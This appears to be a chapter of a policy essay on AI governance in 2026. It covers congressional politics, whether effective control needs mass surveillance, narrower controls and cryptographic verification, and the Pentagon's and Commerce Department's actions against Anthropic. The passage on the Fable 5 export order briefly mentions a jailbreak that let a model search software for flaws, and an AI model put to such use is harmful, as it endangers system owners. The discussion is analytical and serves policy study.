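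In November the Democrats won both houses of Congress. Lau and colleagues put their majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House, and say voters appear to have given legislators a mandate on AI. More than half of voters said in an NBC exit poll that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress* puts the share at 65 per cent among Democrats and 39 per cent among Republicans.

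The election gave a weaker mandate on AI than the exit poll suggests. The poll combined AI with data centres, so it also counted people angry about their electricity bills. On election night, PBS News' *Democrats take control of the Senate after winning key midterm races* (2026) attributed the result to high prices, the war in Iran and worries about corruption. Wiblin himself ranks AI fourth or fifth among the reasons for the result.

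A bill usually needs 60 votes to pass the Senate, so the Democrats would need four Republican votes. Trump can also veto any bill Congress passes, and before the election he promised to become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house. If every member voted and every Democrat was in favour, that would require 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives. Wiblin thinks Congress could not override a veto of strong rules at today's level of concern.

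Congress can get around a veto by attaching AI rules to a bill that the president needs, such as the annual defence budget. Leaders of both parties in the House have supported adding chip restrictions to this year's. Congress can also make executives testify under oath, which may reveal more about the agent incidents than the companies have published. Democratic committee leaders asked five companies in October to report such incidents, but they didn't yet control the House. AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026) quotes Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, who thinks legislation is much more likely than people expect.

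Even without a veto, Congress would probably be slow. AP found no consensus in December on what a bill should include or whether federal rules should replace state rules. Some Democrats want a special committee on AI, but Lau and colleagues report that incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their own committees' jurisdiction. The new Congress doesn't meet until January 2027. If Trump vetoed every strong bill from then until his term ends in January 2029, the length of tasks AI can handle would double about six more times at the four-month rate.

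### What the rival views make of the record

Suleyman and Bhaskar expected governments to fail at containment largely because states are weak. So far, the American record supports their forecast better than their explanation. Federal officials had the money and legal tools to test frontier models before 2026, but they couldn't agree that they should. This diagnosis is slightly more hopeful than theirs, because voters can replace an unwilling government, whereas a weak state may take decades to strengthen.

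Narayanan and Kapoor can point out that the EU's rules on hiring software may still come into force before most employers depend on it. Legislators had no such lead time with the agent incidents. Toner's approach also requires more than a quick official reaction. The testing order and the accord both came within a few months, but neither repaired any hospital's computers.

People who want early restraint think that governments act only after a shock, which fits the history of the test ban and Three Mile Island. Wiblin guesses that it will take another event at least as shocking as the Hugging Face attack to change Trump's mind or produce enough votes to override him. He wants people to draft good legislation now, because the legislators who take it up after the shock will be angrier and know less about AI. But a country that waits for a shock is relying on the kind of warning that Barnett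 thinks may not come in time.

Leicht would notice that the White House acted fastest, producing the testing order and the accord without a vote in Congress. If legislators keep arguing while the executive improvises, the executive will end up with most of the power. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) sees an advantage in the same deadlock. A bill must be modest to survive Trump's veto, and he thinks modest rules could deal with the main concerns without holding back innovation.

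The record also partly supports those who expect states to lose their functions to companies. Officials learned much of what they know about the incidents from the companies' own reports, and California had to investigate to get its figure of 80. Private auditors can help only if they are independent. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories so that the laboratories will keep working with them. The governor's panel suggests that the state might choose which auditor examines each company, much as a court appoints its own expert.

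## Whether effective control requires mass surveillance or unchecked power

Suleyman and Bhaskar's sixth premise is that control strict enough to prevent a catastrophe would mean watching everybody, because the attacker might be anyone. They doubt that a measure as limited as a state-appointed auditor inspecting only a handful of AI companies could work. If the premise is true, faster governments and better laws won't produce balanced control.

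### A monitor around every neck

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nick Bostrom imagines a system of mass surveillance in which every person on Earth wears a "freedom tag", a pendant with microphones and cameras pointing in several directions. Software interprets the sound and pictures in real time. If it detects something suspicious, it sends the feed to an officer, who can question the wearer through a speaker or send the police. The system includes some privacy protections, such as automatic blurring, and other people and software monitor the officers.

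He calculates that if the system cost about $140 a person each year, monitoring the whole world would cost less than 1 per cent of global economic output. For today's population, that would be about $1.1 trillion a year, less than half of world military spending.

Without AI, the system would be too expensive to run. If one watcher could follow 20 people at once for 40 hours a week, watching 8.2 billion people day and night would take about 1.7 billion watchers, nearly half the world's workforce. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had roughly one employee or informant for every 60 people and still couldn't listen to most conversations.

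AI could replace nearly all of the watchers. If a model could check one picture for a hundredth of a cent, Bostrom's $140 would pay for 1.4 million pictures a year, or four for every minute that a person is awake. That would leave no money for the pendants or the network, but the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen so quickly that cost probably won't prevent such a system for long.

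Accuracy may be a bigger obstacle. Suppose one person in a million attempts mass murder each year, and the software wrongly accuses only one person in a million each day. It would still accuse about three million innocent people worldwide each year, or 365 for every real attacker. If it were wrong about one person in 10,000 each day, it would accuse about 300 million. Software is also unlikely to recognise preparations for a biological attack very accurately, because there have been so few attacks to train it on.

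### What surveillance has achieved so far

Existing surveillance systems record much less than Bostrom's pendant would. Some of the best evidence on their effects comes from China. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman combined almost three million Chinese government contracts from 2013 to 2019 with news records of more than 9,000 incidents of unrest. They tested whether unrest led local officials to buy facial recognition, and whether the purchases then reduced unrest.

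The economists found that local governments bought more facial recognition and more high-resolution cameras in the quarter after an episode of unrest. A simple comparison could mislead, because a growing city might have both more protests and a larger police budget. The economists therefore also used the weather, which affects whether people protest but has no obvious connection with police budgets.

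Buying facial recognition also seems to have reduced unrest. Weather that usually brings people out to protest led to less unrest in places that had already bought a lot of the technology. This evidence is indirect, since those places may have become more repressive in other ways, and news records may miss protests that the police break up quickly. The companies that won the contracts then developed more software for both commercial customers and the government, so repression also helped the industry grow.

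A tool that police buy for public security can therefore protect a government from its citizens. In a related study of exports, the same economists found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than strong democracies to import Chinese facial recognition, especially in years of unrest.

Strong democracies also use the technology, though less research has examined its political effects there. London's Metropolitan Police reported that its live cameras scanned more than three million faces in the year to September 2025 and contributed to 962 arrests. The force counted ten people wrongly flagged, eight of them Black. The cameras check faces against a police list, so they would probably miss someone planning a first attack.

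After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US National Security Agency collected records of a large share of Americans' phone calls, aiming to find attackers nobody had identified. In 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, reported that it had found no threat to the United States where the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation. This finding counts against the assumption that a government that collects everything will find the rare attacker, although a future programme might do better because AI could learn more from such records than analysts could then.

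### Whom narrower controls affect

Most of the controls governments are considering affect far fewer people. The table compares them with the checks AI companies already run on what their customers ask.

| Control | Who is affected | What the inspector learns | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring large data centres | Owners of a few hundred buildings | How many chips there are and whether they are training a model | Small clusters and finished models |
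| Licensing frontier developers | A few dozen companies at most | Test results and security measures | Foreign developers and models already published |
| Screening DNA orders | Laboratories that buy DNA | Who ordered a dangerous sequence, and why | Suppliers outside the law and stolen pathogens |
| Checking the identity of cloud customers | Companies and people who rent many chips | Names and the amount of computing they use | Small rentals and privately owned machines |
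| Checking requests to commercial AI models | Hundreds of millions of users | Possibly the content of private conversations | Open-weight models on private machines |

The first two controls barely affect ordinary people. Licensing poses a different danger, because an official who can refuse a licence has power over every company that needs one.

The effect of identity checks depends on where a government sets the threshold. Checking only customers who rent more than 1,000 chips would affect few people and could reveal an attempt to train a large model, but it would miss someone who rents one server to run a stolen model. A threshold low enough to catch that person would also affect university students and small shops.

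Checking requests comes closest to mass surveillance, and private companies already do it. OpenAI said in October 2025 that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users. Software can screen most of their conversations without any employee reading them, but the company still has the text, and a government may demand it. A law could limit government access by letting investigators see a conversation only after a specific warning and with a court's permission.

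### Answering one question without seeing the rest

Cryptography can limit what an inspector learns. SecureDNA, a free screening service, turns each short piece of a DNA order into a scrambled code, using a secret key that it divides among several servers. It scrambles its list of dangerous sequences in the same way and looks for matches. It can then report a match without revealing the customer's harmless designs to its operators or letting the customer read the list of dangerous sequences.

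Similar ideas may work for AI training. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally record a fingerprint of the model they are training. A fingerprint is a short code that changes if the model changes but doesn't reveal the model. Inspectors would later examine a random sample of chips, and the owner would have to show that the training runs it had declared produce the same fingerprints. Each side would learn whether the other had kept to the agreement, while companies kept their models secret. The scheme would need secure chips and a checking site that both sides trusted.

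A simpler method is to leave the information with the customer. The version of Claude that Anthropic built for American national security agencies records a risk score for each request, but Anthropic can't see the scores. This protects the agency's secrets, although it means the agency has to police itself.

These methods keep data private but don't limit what inspectors may look for. In 2021 Apple announced a system that would check photos being uploaded to its cloud storage against a list of known images of child abuse, without showing Apple other photos. Critics objected that a government could make Apple add political images to the list, and that users would have no way to tell. Apple dropped the plan in 2022. A secret list of dangerous DNA sequences has the same weakness in principle, so scientists outside the government should be able to inspect it. The DNA list would be harder to abuse,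 though, because it would be little use for finding people by their political opinions.

### Defences that don't watch people

Cleaner indoor air would slow an epidemic without anyone having to find the person who started it. Doubling the rate at which ventilation and filters remove virus from a room roughly halves the amount in the air. If a classroom's air changes twice an hour and filters add the equivalent of six more changes an hour, the air will contain about a quarter as much virus as it would without the filters. Far-ultraviolet lamps can also kill germs in the air, though builders have to keep them from producing too much ozone.

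Governments can also look for pathogens in sewage and in the waste tanks of aircraft. Sequencing can detect new viruses as well as known ones, and a sample from a whole city mixes material from too many people to identify any of them. If an outbreak doubles every week, finding it four weeks sooner means a sixteenth as many people have caught the disease when the response begins.

Software developers can remove whole classes of flaws without knowing who the attackers are. Google began writing more new Android code in programming languages that prevent common memory errors, and the share of Android's security flaws that came from such errors fell from 76 per cent in 2019 to 24 per cent in 2024.

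Each defence leaves gaps. Air filters do nothing against a disease that spreads through food, insects or sex. They also might not clean the air fast enough to protect people in the room where someone releases a toxin. Sewage testing can't prevent the first infections. Safer programming languages don't help much with the old code in a hospital's scanners or a water company's pumps, or with an employee who gives away a password.

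### Dangerous models on small machines

None of the AI controls in the table works on a dangerous model that someone has already downloaded to a private computer. The user needs no licence or cloud account, and no company can read their requests. To find every copy, a government would have to search hundreds of millions of private computers, which would reveal almost as much about people as Bostrom's pendant would.

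Without mass surveillance, a government can still act where the user needs something besides the AI model. Someone who asks a model at home how to make a virus also needs DNA or a live sample, and a hacker needs a target with an unrepaired flaw. Police can watch a particular suspect with a warrant, as they did before AI. Most of these barriers would not stop fraud and harassment, but a society can survive those crimes while it improves its defences.

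Limited controls would probably fail if, before clean air and early detection were common, a laptop could run a model that guided a novice in making a pandemic virus from materials that no supplier checks. Bostrom's argument for watching everyone would then become much stronger. The 2025 laboratory trial found nothing close to this, though the models it tested are now old. For now, the danger from small machines is a reason to secure DNA supplies and improve the air in buildings quickly, but only a weak reason to search people's computers.

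### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A government may take more power than effective control requires. In 2026 the American government twice used national security powers against Anthropic, and the first case began with a disagreement about surveillance.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two. It thought Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law hadn't anticipated. These restrictions were only contractual, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).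 Anthropic couldn't enforce them technically, see how the Pentagon used the model, or switch it off.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would either label it a "supply chain risk", which treated the company as a danger to national security, or compel it under the Defense Production Act, which treated it as essential. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it, even business unrelated to defence.

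The Pentagon relied on two procurement laws, which led to cases in two courts. Section 3252 of title 10 lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive military computer systems if an "adversary" might sabotage them. He must first find in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and he must notify Congress. Under section 4713 of title 41, which comes from a 2018 law on the security of government supply chains, an excluded company has 60 days to ask the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, to review the decision (Hickey 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*).

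Within a month, Judge Rita Lin in California suspended the measures she was reviewing, and on 27 August she ruled against them. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism and hadn't given it a chance to respond first. The government's entire rationale was in a four-page memo, written after Hegseth had announced the result. Government lawyers had backed away from the claim that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during a military operation, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Section 3252 didn't allow Hegseth to order a boycott by contractors. Lin rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

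The D.C. Circuit reached a different result under the other law, refusing on 8 April to suspend the exclusion. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interference with the military during a war (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called AI "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). If unpredictability were enough to justify exclusion, the Pentagon could exclude almost any AI company.

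On 25 September the court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse military tasks. It had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions but said the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't cover "a contractor’s honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

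The Pentagon has a reasonable argument for refusing the contract. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) objects that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses of its technology. Commanders shouldn't have to discover during a battle that their software won't perform a task. Voters also never chose Anthropic to decide how much surveillance is acceptable. But the Pentagon could have solved both problems by buying from another supplier, and Anthropic had offered to help with the switch. If Congress wants to limit AI surveillance of Americans, it can pass a law that binds every supplier.

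By late November, Anthropic had asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic also objected in the petition that the majority excused missing procedures because following them wouldn't have changed the secretary's mind. By that reasoning, a company's right to respond protects it less when an official is more determined.

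The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive since 2018. In the meantime, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, while the rest of the government may use it.

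### Eighteen days of export controls on Fable 5

The second case moved much faster. A few days after releasing Fable 5, Anthropic received an order at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June to stop all foreign nationals from using that model or the less restricted Mythos 5. Mint's *Anthropic ‘abruptly’ disables Fable 5, Mythos 5* reports that the order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic turned both models off for every customer.

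Anthropic said it hadn't received a detailed explanation. It believed officials were worried about a jailbreak that let Fable 5 look for flaws in software. *US Govt Orders Anthropic To Suspend Foreign Access* reports Anthropic's reply that the demonstration found only a few minor, known flaws, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Officials may have had evidence that they couldn't share, but outsiders had no way to judge.

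The order's legal basis was the Commerce Department's power over exports. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Commerce normally acts under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which exempts most decisions made under it from the usual procedure for challenging a federal agency in court. If Commerce used that law here, Anthropic could have asked officials to reconsider or brought a constitutional claim, but it had no ordinary right to have a judge review the order.

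No court ruled on the order before it ended. On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic for two weeks to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*). Customers began to regain access on 1 July, according to Stanciuc's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (2026). The headline of Zafar's *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (2026) says Commerce never explained the controls.

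The order shows that a government can stop people from using a closed model without watching any of them. The government sent one message to one company, and the model became unavailable. But to obey the order as worded without turning the model off for everyone, Anthropic would have had to check each user's nationality. An order to disable the risky hacking features would have required no information about anyone.

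### A test for powers over AI

The NSA's phone-records programme suggests four questions for judging whether a power over AI is compatible with balanced control:

- **Legal authority:** Does a published law clearly give officials this power for this purpose? The NSA relied on a secret reading of the Patriot Act, which a federal appeals court rejected in 2015.
- **Independent review:** Can someone outside the executive examine the evidence and stop the action in time? A secret court approved the phone programme after hearing only the government's side.
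- **Narrow scope:** Does the measure affect only the people or activities that create the danger? The NSA collected the records of millions of people it had no reason to suspect.
- **Expiry:** Does the power end unless officials justify keeping it? Congress ended the bulk collection in June 2015, when the relevant part of the Patriot Act was due to expire and members had to vote.

The table applies these questions to the 2026 cases, with the Pentagon's measures divided according to the court that reviewed them.

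| | Measures reviewed in California | Exclusion reviewed in Washington | Fable 5 order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | Court found the main measures unlawful | Upheld 2–1, with a request for rehearing | Export controls, which no court tested |
| Independent review | Suspended within a month, ruled unlawful after six | No suspension; ruling after more than six months | None before the order ended |
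| Narrow scope | No, because it included contractors' unrelated business | Partly, because it covers only Pentagon work | No, because it covered every foreign user |
| Expiry | None | None | No announced end date; lasted 18 days |

None of the three cases passes. The California case came closest to working as a check, because a judge suspended the measures while Anthropic still had most of its customers. The Fable 5 order did less lasting damage but faced the weakest check. Officials ended it by their own choice, and Anthropic had a strong reason to be agreeable while it waited. Leicht expects this kind of informal bargaining.

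Officials can fairly object that a court would be too slow if a model were about to help someone start a pandemic. A temporary block that lapses unless a judge extends it would meet this objection. An initial 14 days and a 14-day extension would have given officials more than the 18 days they took in the case of Fable 5.

The judge would need to see secret evidence, and court review of such evidence has often been weak. The secret court that approved the phone programme rejected only about a dozen of nearly 34,000 surveillance applications between 1979 and 2012. This may be partly because officials withdrew or changed weak applications before a ruling, but nobody was there to argue against the applications. A court reviewing AI orders should therefore hear from a security-cleared lawyer who argues for the company and its users, and from a technical expert who can try the jailbreak.
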